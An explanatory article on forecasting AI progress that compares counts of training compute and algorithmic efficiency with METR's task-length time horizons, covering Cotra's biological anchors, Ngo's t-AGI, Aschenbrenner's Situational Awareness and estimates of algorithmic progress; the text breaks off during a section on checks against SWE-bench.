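# Task-length doubling times and compute counts in forecasts of AI progress

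## Two ways to measure AI progress

Most forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) take a quantity that has grown steadily for years and extrapolate it to a level that matters, such as the point where AI systems could do the work of skilled professionals. Most of these forecasts use either computing power or task length. Computing power here means the amount of arithmetic a developer uses to train a model. Task length measures the jobs a finished system can complete by the number of hours a person would need to do them.

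Until 2024 the best-known quantitative forecasts, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, counted computing power. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured task length instead. It was published in March 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The paper found that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and many forecasters began to use that doubling time.

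Computing power is an input that developers can buy more of, while task length is an output that measures what the finished system can do. A forecaster who tracks computing power can look up budgets and construction plans for the next few years, but still has to guess what the resulting models will be able to do. Tracking task length avoids that guess but doesn't directly show what is causing the increase.

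### Compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post on an older forecast, puts OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 at about 10^23 FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI gives about 2.5 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM, released two years later. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and two OOMs are a factor of one hundred. The increase from GPT-3 to PaLM was about 1.4 OOMs.

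Researchers can improve models by using more compute or by finding more efficient methods. Forecasters call it algorithmic progress when new methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved roughly every nine months.

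Effective compute puts both kinds of progress into one number. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defined it as software multiplied by physical compute, and split the physical part into price and budget:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

In his illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software, so a count of effective compute needs a reference date. Astral Codex Ten reports Epoch estimates that physical training compute has grown 3.6x a year and that better algorithms have made each operation worth 3.0x more a year. Because these factors multiply, their orders of magnitude (OOMs) add, giving roughly 0.56 plus 0.48, or just over one OOM of effective compute a year.

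The software factor is harder to measure than the number of operations, which a developer can count directly. Researchers estimate algorithmic quality indirectly, by fixing a level of performance and working out how much compute later methods need to reach it. Effective compute is therefore partly a measure of output as well as input, and the result depends on the performance they choose. Epoch AI warned that ImageNet could overstate general progress, because some tricks help only with ImageNet. Astral Codex Ten describes how easy tasks can instead understate progress, because researchers had already made most of the gains on them. It reports that later research found the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

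### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace, though people often read it as the time the AI can keep working on its own. METR adds that when an AI does solve a task, it is usually much faster than a human. A task that takes a person an hour counts as an hour even if a model finishes it in a small part of that time.

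Horizons have also grown by orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 (2019) at about two seconds and OpenAI's o3 (2025) at about 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300, or three and a half OOMs.

### Converting between growth rates

People who count compute tend to speak of OOMs per year, and people who count task length tend to speak of doubling times, meaning the calendar time in which a quantity doubles. The two idioms are interchangeable. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after T months it has grown by g^(T/12). Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

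T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Growth of one OOM a year (g = 10) means a doubling time T of 3.6 months. A doubling every seven months means g = 2^(12/7), which is about 3.3x, or half an OOM, a year. Dividing 3.6 by the doubling time in months gives OOMs per year.

Compute forecasters have also used doubling times. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI, who found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Epoch AI later judged that rate too aggressive, with evidence that the trend was already breaking when Amodei and Hernandez published it. Davidson worked in OOMs. In a simplified version of his model that ignored any help from AI in AI research, effective compute in the largest training run grew by 0.7 OOMs a year at first and then by 0.4.

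| Quantity | Factor per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2012–2018 (Amodei and Hernandez) | 11.6 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| Effective compute, Epoch estimates (Astral Codex Ten) | 10.7 | 1.03 | 3.5 |
| Effective compute, early rate (Davidson) | 5.0 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 50% time horizon, 2019–2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | 3.3 | 0.52 | 7 |
| Effective compute, later rate (Davidson) | 2.5 | 0.4 | 9.0 |

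The formula converts growth rates, but it cannot convert compute into task length. An OOM of compute is ten times as much arithmetic, while an OOM of time horizon is the difference between a six-minute task and a one-hour task. According to the table, effective compute doubled about twice for every doubling of the time horizon, but this only compares two trends over roughly the same years. Further argument would be needed to show that quadrupling effective compute causes task length to double, or that it will continue to do so.

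### Cotra's effective horizon length

Forecasters tied AI progress to computing power long before language models existed. A short history in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared the speed of computers with the number of operations per second in a human brain. Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil settled on 2029, and Legg has said since 2001 that there is a 50% chance by 2028. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much compute it would take to *train* something like a brain. Davidson's model and Epoch's later one, GATE, used her method to estimate that requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. With that effect and larger budgets, Davidson's model gave a median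 date of 2043 for AI that can do essentially all cognitive work, compared with 2053 for Cotra's framework.

Cotra's report matters for task length as well, because it contains a "horizon". Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, set out to find the year in which some developer could afford to train a transformative model, one with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much training compute that would take with 2020 algorithms, then projected algorithmic progress, chip prices and budgets until the sum became affordable. For the compute requirement she had no data to extrapolate, so she used six comparisons with biology. These are the "biological anchors" that gave the report its usual name. Epoch AI, in a summary of the report, gives these central estimates and weights:

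| Anchor | Basis | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 to 10^3 subjective seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^3 to 10^6 subjective seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^6 to 10^9 subjective seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
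| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% went to the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

The three neural-network anchors, which carry most of the weight, differ only in effective horizon length, Cotra's term for the amount of data needed to determine whether a slight adjustment to a model during training helped. Cotra counted it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a human would take in during a second (for a language model, three or four words). For a true-or-false question about a sentence, the horizon might be the length of the sentence. For an action whose consequences take weeks to appear, it might be millions of subjective seconds.

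In the forecast it works as a multiplier:

training compute ≈ FLOP per subjective second × number of data points × subjective seconds per data point

Cotra estimated the first term from the brain. The number of data points follows from the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. She had almost no evidence for the last term, the effective horizon length, and called it the largest source of uncertainty in the report. Her range ran from one subjective second to a billion, which is about 32 years. Each thousandfold increase in horizon length raises the central estimate in the table by a factor of about 300. The median of the final distribution was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. When she announced the draft, she described the particular numbers as "very much in flux".

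METR's time horizon has little in common with Cotra's effective horizon beyond the name. Cotra's is a property of a training problem, and a longer one makes the model harder to build soon because it multiplies the compute needed for training. METR's is a property of a finished model, where a longer horizon means greater capability. The two lengths can also differ for the same task. In a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, Cotra says that noisy feedback and rare but very important inputs, among other things, lengthen the effective horizon. A task that takes a person ten seconds could have a long effective horizon for either reason.

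Still, the AI Futures Project describes a plausible link between the two. Developers train models mostly on short tasks because these are cheap to run and easy to grade. Nobody can have a model practise founding a company a billion times, and even a billion attempts at a ten-hour video game would take ten billion hours. So one would expect models to be good at short tasks and poor at long ones, which is the pattern METR found.

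Forecasters already disagreed about how far long tasks require long training before METR measured task lengths. In a 2023 online discussion, one forecaster put the training requirement for transformative AI at around 10^29 FLOP and attributed something like 10^36 to Cotra and others. The forecaster reasoned that training on short tasks, with a little fine-tuning on longer ones, would probably be enough. The difference between the two estimates is seven orders of magnitude, or about seven years of growth at one order of magnitude a year. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) had already raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, citing the potential for short-horizon training as one reason.

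The two horizons are easy to confuse. Astral Codex Ten uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's shortest anchor, because models can already do tasks that take humans seconds and are not yet general intelligences. This treats her horizon as the length of plan an AI must be able to carry out. Under her own definition, the results could instead support the shortest anchor. If a model learned mainly by predicting the next word and could then finish hour-long tasks, that would be evidence that training with short horizons can produce the ability to do much longer tasks.

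The post is more convincing about the forecast's error, which was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied on a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, doubling every six and a half months, while Epoch's estimates give 10.7x a year. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030.

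### Ngo's t-AGI

The closer precursor to METR's measure does not use compute. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a scale. A system counts as a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert has time t for the task. A 1-second AGI can recognise objects and answer trivia. A 1-hour AGI can do most tasks in white-collar jobs, a 1-month AGI can found a startup or write an operating system, and a 1-year AGI beats humans at "basically everything", since people can nearly always split longer projects into parts. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to becoming 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming 1-hour AGIs.

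The time limit applies only to the humans. A commenter thought it would be cheating to give people one second to answer a question while the AI had unlimited time, but Ngo replied that this difference was the whole point of the framework. He expected longer tasks to be harder for AI because staying coherent over time is difficult even for humans, and because a model in a long episode moves further from what it saw in training. He also cited Cotra's report for the claim that training on long tasks takes much more compute.

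Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of measuring AI against human time, and they took from him the one-month target (167 working hours) for their extrapolation. Ngo's definition of a 1-month AGI covers most cognitive tasks and requires beating most experts, while a METR time horizon covers a particular set of software and research tasks and requires success some fraction of the time. Kwa and colleagues therefore point out that saying an AI has a one-month time horizon is a much weaker claim than saying it is a 1-month AGI.

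One objection to Ngo applies to any scale based on task length. A commenter who had once spent a month or two designing a new type of lidar (a laser range-finder) argued that the important thing is what the person does during the month. Summarising an enormous book and inventing a new device may both take that long, but the inventor builds concepts that exist nowhere on the internet, and the commenter thought language models would never be able to do this. Ngo accepted that AI would not become capable of all one-month tasks at once, and claimed only that it would become capable of them closer together in time than one would otherwise expect.

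The same discussion included an early guess that t would grow by one OOM every year and a half, give or take a factor of two. That is a doubling every 5.4 months, with a range of about 3 to 11 months, which includes METR's seven. Another participant expected the OOMs to come slowly at first and then faster, partly because skill at half-hour tasks would carry over to longer ones and partly because AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research.

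## Situational Awareness (2024): progress counted in compute

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, is the fullest forecast of AI progress based on counting compute. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

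Aschenbrenner started from two familiar models, GPT-2 and GPT-4, whereas Cotra had started from the compute that a transformative model would need. He counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute between the two models, judged how much more capable GPT-4 was, and argued that developers would add about as many orders of magnitude again by the end of 2027.

### The three terms

Aschenbrenner splits progress into physical training compute, algorithmic efficiency and what he calls "unhobbling". He estimates that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year.

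Aschenbrenner uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute: about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 (2019), 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 (2020), and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (2023). He puts the total rise at 3,000x to 10,000x, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The long-run trend of half an OOM a year would have given only 2 OOMs over those four years. Much of the excess came with GPT-3, when OpenAI went from a smaller experiment to a run that filled a data centre. GPT-4 then needed a new and much bigger cluster, so Aschenbrenner projects from the slower long-run trend.

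Aschenbrenner bases his rate for algorithms mainly on the nine-month doubling time that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). That converts to 0.4 OOMs a year, which he rounds up to 0.5. The paper's 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months converts to about 1 to 0.14 OOMs a year. For GPT-2 to GPT-4, he counts only 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic gains, because GPT-3 was mostly a bigger GPT-2.

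Aschenbrenner also uses prices to check his estimate of algorithmic progress. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had. The cost of running a model roughly follows its number of parameters, and under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws of 2022 the parameter count should grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute. If the cost stayed flat, better algorithms must have offset that growth. He calls this calculation naive, and it is, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

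Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that get more out of abilities a model already has. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers people prefer, made human raters like a small model as much as one over 100 times larger without RLHF. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers improved its mathematics as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute. On METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and surrounding software later raised the score to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner guesses that unhobbling has mattered about as much as compute or algorithms, but he finds it hard to measure on the same scale and leaves it out of his total.

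| Term | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (OOMs) | GPT-4 to end of 2027 (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Sum: effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling (not in the sum) | Base model to chatbot | Chatbot to agent |

Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. A laboratory that needed three months to train GPT-4 could then train an equally good model in about a minute.

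One OOM a year for four years gives 4 OOMs, one short of Aschenbrenner's best guess. To reach 5, either physical compute has to grow by 3 OOMs, which he calls plausible (he calls 2 "very likely"), or the count has to start in 2022, when OpenAI says it finished GPT-4's main training run. At 3 OOMs in total, the low end of his range, there would be no second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

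Aschenbrenner says one obstacle, a shortage of training data, could make the compute count irrelevant. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while a large public scrape of the internet holds about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Repeating the same text helps less and less, and hardly at all after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner expects developers to get round the shortage with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, largely because deep learning has overcome every earlier supposed limit. He also says there is a real chance that the shortage will stall progress.

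An addendum to the chapter uses the count in an argument that doesn't rely on subjective comparisons. Aschenbrenner argues that people should spread their uncertainty about AGI over OOMs, not years. Moore's law gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade even at its best, and he expects more than 10 OOMs of effective compute in the 2020s. Much of that growth can happen only once. Spending rose from a million dollars a model, but it can't keep rising this way once clusters cost hundreds of billions, and chips can specialise for AI only so far. This decade therefore covers an unusually large share of the possible OOM requirements for AGI, and if AGI doesn't arrive by the early 2030s, it may be a long way off. This argument holds up better than the 2027 date because it doesn't depend on how much capability each OOM adds, only on the threshold not being far outside the range.

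### From OOMs to ability

To support the 2027 date, Aschenbrenner compares models to schoolchildren. He likens GPT-2 roughly to a preschooler, since it could string together a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. He likens GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, one that beat most real high-schoolers on standardised exams. If about 5 OOMs took models from preschool to the end of high school, he reasons, about 5 more should take them to the level of PhDs and experts. He calls the comparison "difficult and flawed" but bases the projection on it.

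He also remarks that AI has been developing at about three times the speed of a child. Taken literally, a 17-year-old in 2023 becomes a 29-year-old in 2027, about the right age for a junior AI researcher. Between those ages, people improve mainly by studying one field for years, doing jobs that last months and remembering what went wrong, rather than by becoming cleverer. Aschenbrenner's list of GPT-4's limitations includes having no long-term memory and being unable to work on something on its own for a day or a week. By this comparison, much of the next gain therefore comes from unhobbling, which he left out of the sum.

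Unhobbling also makes his starting point, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, harder to interpret. OpenAI turned a base model into a chatbot during that period, so the gain in ability came from about 5 OOMs plus an uncounted amount of unhobbling. We therefore can't infer from it what another 5 OOMs would do alone.

Describing models by school age also obscures how uneven their abilities were. GPT-4 outscored most high-schoolers on exams, but by itself it solved only about 2% of the real software problems in SWE-bench, which are much closer to the job in the forecast than the exams are.

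Aschenbrenner gives better evidence for steady returns to compute than the comparison with schoolchildren. He cites scaling laws that hold over more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and OpenAI's results for GPT-4, where performance on coding problems improved predictably over 6 orders of magnitude. These are good grounds for expecting scores to keep rising, but they don't show which score would mean that a model can do an AI researcher's job. In a footnote, he adds that finding a predictable trend is usually a matter of choosing the right graph, which is easier after the results are in.

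The compute count supports a forecast of much better models by 2027 if the trends last, but the claim that they would match an AI researcher remains a guess. Two months after *Situational Awareness* was published, Kannegieter (2024) similarly argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner says his error bars are large, but he also writes, without a hedge, "We are on course for AGI by 2027."

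### Tokens as working time

One of the unhobblings he expected comes with a scale of its own, in hours and months. It concerns inference compute, the computing power a finished model uses while it works on a task. By his estimate GPT-4 could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, and converted tokens into working time:

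| Tokens used on a problem | Equivalent human working time | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes (ChatGPT in 2024) | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Multiple months | 4 OOMs |

This included task length in a compute count nine months before METR published its trend. But Aschenbrenner's table measures how long a model thinks, while a time horizon measures which tasks it gets right. He defined the table so that ten times as many tokens equals ten times as much human work, even though a model could write a million tokens and accomplish nothing. He acknowledged that the models of 2024 tended to go off course or get stuck, and thought a modest amount of reinforcement learning might fix this by teaching them to plan and to catch their own mistakes.

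He then converted inference compute back into training compute. In a 2021 study of the board game Hex, about 1.2 extra OOMs of inference compute made up for 1 OOM less of training compute. At that rate, 4 extra OOMs of inference compute would be worth about 3 OOMs of training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a similar rate of about 1.4 OOMs of inference per OOM of training, which would make 4 OOMs worth 2.9. However, MIRI also found that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens, so a given model may not be able to use all 4 extra OOMs.

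Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* identifies a confusion that affects the table. A capable worker spends more effort on a bigger job, but giving the same worker more time for a job that is too hard may bring much worse returns. Redwood's example is that, for tasks that are easy to check, 8x more inference compute might double the time horizon. At that rate, 4 OOMs would lengthen tasks about 21-fold, from five minutes to a little under two hours, whereas Aschenbrenner's table reaches months.

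Aschenbrenner was still right that there was a lot to gain from using more compute at inference. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier models with large inference budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and healthcare. They found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer agents.

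### The forecasts after one year

An audit published in June 2025 compared the essay's forecasts with public data and found them roughly on track. Its compute trend line starts at GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and rises by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an OOM above the line, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to half an OOM below it.

The auditor estimated algorithmic progress at about 0.55 OOMs a year, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.8, by multiplying the savings researchers had claimed for better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), designs that use only part of the network at a time, and cleaner data. One reader objected that many new optimisers are said to offer large savings but few are ever used in big training runs. The auditor estimated unhobbling at 0.56 OOMs a year using a similar method, which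 the auditor called unrigorous.

Investment, chip production and power use also matched the essay's forecasts. Its trend required the largest single training job to use about 300,000 top-end chips by mid-2025, but the largest verifiable jobs used 100,000 to 150,000. AI revenue was several months behind its forecast.

All of these except revenue are inputs or signs of investment. The audit did not settle whether models' abilities were growing in proportion to the inputs, which was already the doubtful step. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) covered the essay's broader claims and marked three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four as open or too early to grade. *How did Leo do* (2026) is weaker evidence because the AI model Claude did most of the analysis.

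### Estimates of algorithmic progress

In 2024, half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year seemed a reasonable estimate of algorithmic progress based on the research. Published estimates have since come to vary so widely that the choice between them can change the total count of OOMs.

The lower figures come from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each predicted standard samples of text. Their starting point was a scaling law for the prediction error L of a model with N parameters and D units of training data:

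L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let each parameter and each unit of data count for more every year, then found the growth rates that best fitted the models. Effective compute doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it grew 2.7x a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text.

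*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated algorithmic progress at about 3x a year from the falling price of achieving a given benchmark score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares both results with a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and for a while the estimates seemed to agree.

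Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6x. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score C and related it to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The reported values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give a factor of exp(1.77), or about 6.

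The estimate of k is based on only twelve of Meta's Llama models, in three families of four. Because k is a divisor in an exponent, small differences in k produce large differences in the estimated rate of progress. The Llama 2 family gives about 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1x to 50x. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much, and they were more suspicious of its result.

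*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) gives even higher estimates. Scher, a researcher at MIRI, looked for the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16x a year and a weighted average was nearly 60x. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher's overall guess was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x, and the commenter agreed that 3x was too low for what Scher was measuring.

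Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that another model has already reached. A developer that is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. The developer of the strongest model cannot do this, so catch-up figures may be too high for Aschenbrenner's count, which depends on the rate of progress at the frontier.

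In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence and settled on about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He added that the number might change with what he'd had for breakfast. Over four years the central estimates add up as follows:

| Estimate | Factor per year | OOMs in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7 | 1.7 |
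| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 1.9 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | 10 | 4.0 |
| Scher, median to weighted average | 16 to 60 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

Aschenbrenner's best guess for compute and algorithms together was 5 orders of magnitude. The estimates differ partly by definition, because the higher ones include part of post-training, which he counts as unhobbling. Anyone who uses 10x a year in his sum and then adds unhobbling counts some gains twice.

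His two terms may not be independent either. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that some improvements save more compute the larger the model is. In one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer who runs the same Transformer on bigger clusters will therefore seem to make algorithmic progress without inventing anything. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that only about 2.6x of a 6,930x efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale.

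If that is right, slower growth in compute would also slow the algorithmic term, reducing the OOMs counted from both. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the result for frontier models extrapolates five OOMs beyond that. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

### Undisclosed training compute

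Outsiders have to estimate even physical compute, which should be the easy part of the count. The GPT-4 figure in Aschenbrenner's table has a fivefold range, equal to more than a year of growth at his rate. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed the compute of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models as impossible to estimate. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, was speculative.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year, or 0.7 OOMs, which is faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. This trend describes the largest training runs, which need not produce the best models. For example, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

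Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on compute figures, so missing figures distort them too. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. Including it could have lowered the measured rate of progress at that level. Ho found too little public data to work out a trend for post-training.

Even a published compute figure can mislead if the developer used distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's training run, so they attribute gains from the compute used to train the larger model it learned from to better algorithms.

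## METR's 2025 study of task length

Kwa and colleagues collected software tasks of very different lengths, timed skilled people on them and ran AI models on the same tasks. This method let METR measure time horizons without knowing how much compute developers had used. A revision of the paper added newer models such as OpenAI's o3.

### The tasks and the human times

The study combines three sets of tasks, 170 in all, and a program scores every attempt.

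| Task suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Write a fast custom routine for a graphics chip |

METR wrote the shortest tasks to measure the oldest models. GPT-3 scored zero on everything in the other two suites, so without the short tasks METR could hardly have traced the trend back before 2023.

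To measure task length, METR collected more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Most of the people had degrees from leading universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the durations of successful attempts. For 21 HCAST tasks with no usable human timing, researchers estimated the length. The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, and a model passes one if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it.

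Nearly half of the human attempts on the two longer suites failed, and METR left them out of its estimates of task length. Its contractors earned bonuses for success and speed, so they often had an incentive to guess or to give up and move on to the next task. But dropping the failures also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which would make the models' horizons too short. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the humans in the same way as for the models, they got about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid the humans for up to eight hours a task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low. Taken literally, it would mean that o3, at 110 minutes, had a longer horizon than the humans whose times were used to measure the tasks.

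### From test runs to a time horizon

Each model attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run Python and shell commands. Kwa and colleagues counted every run as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The method comes from exam scoring, where statisticians estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. METR fixed the difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time, so a model's ability is expressed in minutes. Tasks from large families of similar tasks count for less, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

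The curve is easier to use in terms of odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, its odds of success on a 12-minute task are 4 to 1. That task is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, so 4 = 5^β and β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. A four-hour task is four times as long as the 50% horizon, so the odds are (1/4)^0.86, or about 0.30, and the probability of success p is 0.30 / 1.30, or about 23%. The model would therefore complete nearly a quarter of four-hour tasks, and it would fail a fifth of tasks that take a person 12 minutes.

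### The doubling time and the one-month forecast

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The line fits well, with an R² of at least 0.96, and its slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons but double at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

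The slope is more certain than any single model's horizon. Tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty, so a harder sample would have lowered all the models' horizons together and barely changed the slope. Forecasts also depend mostly on the slope. Going from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 to one month of work (167 hours) takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each, a rate the paper uses for illustration. If every horizon were overestimated by a factor of two, models would reach the one-month horizon 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

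Extending the line gives a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, according to the paper's introduction, though its discussion section ends the range at mid-2030. The central estimate is mid-2029. These ranges account for noise in the data and some choices of method, but not for a change in the trend or a difference between the test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues say account for most of their uncertainty. They already suspected that the trend had changed, because models from 2024 and 2025 were improving faster than the long-run line. At that faster rate, the most likely year for a one-month horizon was 2027, but they had low confidence in this estimate, which used only seven models.

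### Three checks against more realistic work

Unlike most jobs, the test tasks need little background knowledge and involve no other people, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Kwa and colleagues made three comparisons to test whether the trend holds on tasks closer to real work.

METR began with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects with human estimates of how long each fix should take. Horizons also grew exponentially there, doubling in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The faster rate is probably misleading, because the annotators seem to have greatly underestimated how long the easy problems take. They had estimated the time an engineer who already knew the code would need. When METR had people attempt four tasks marked as taking under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating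 the time for easy tasks shortens the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes the growth trend too steep.

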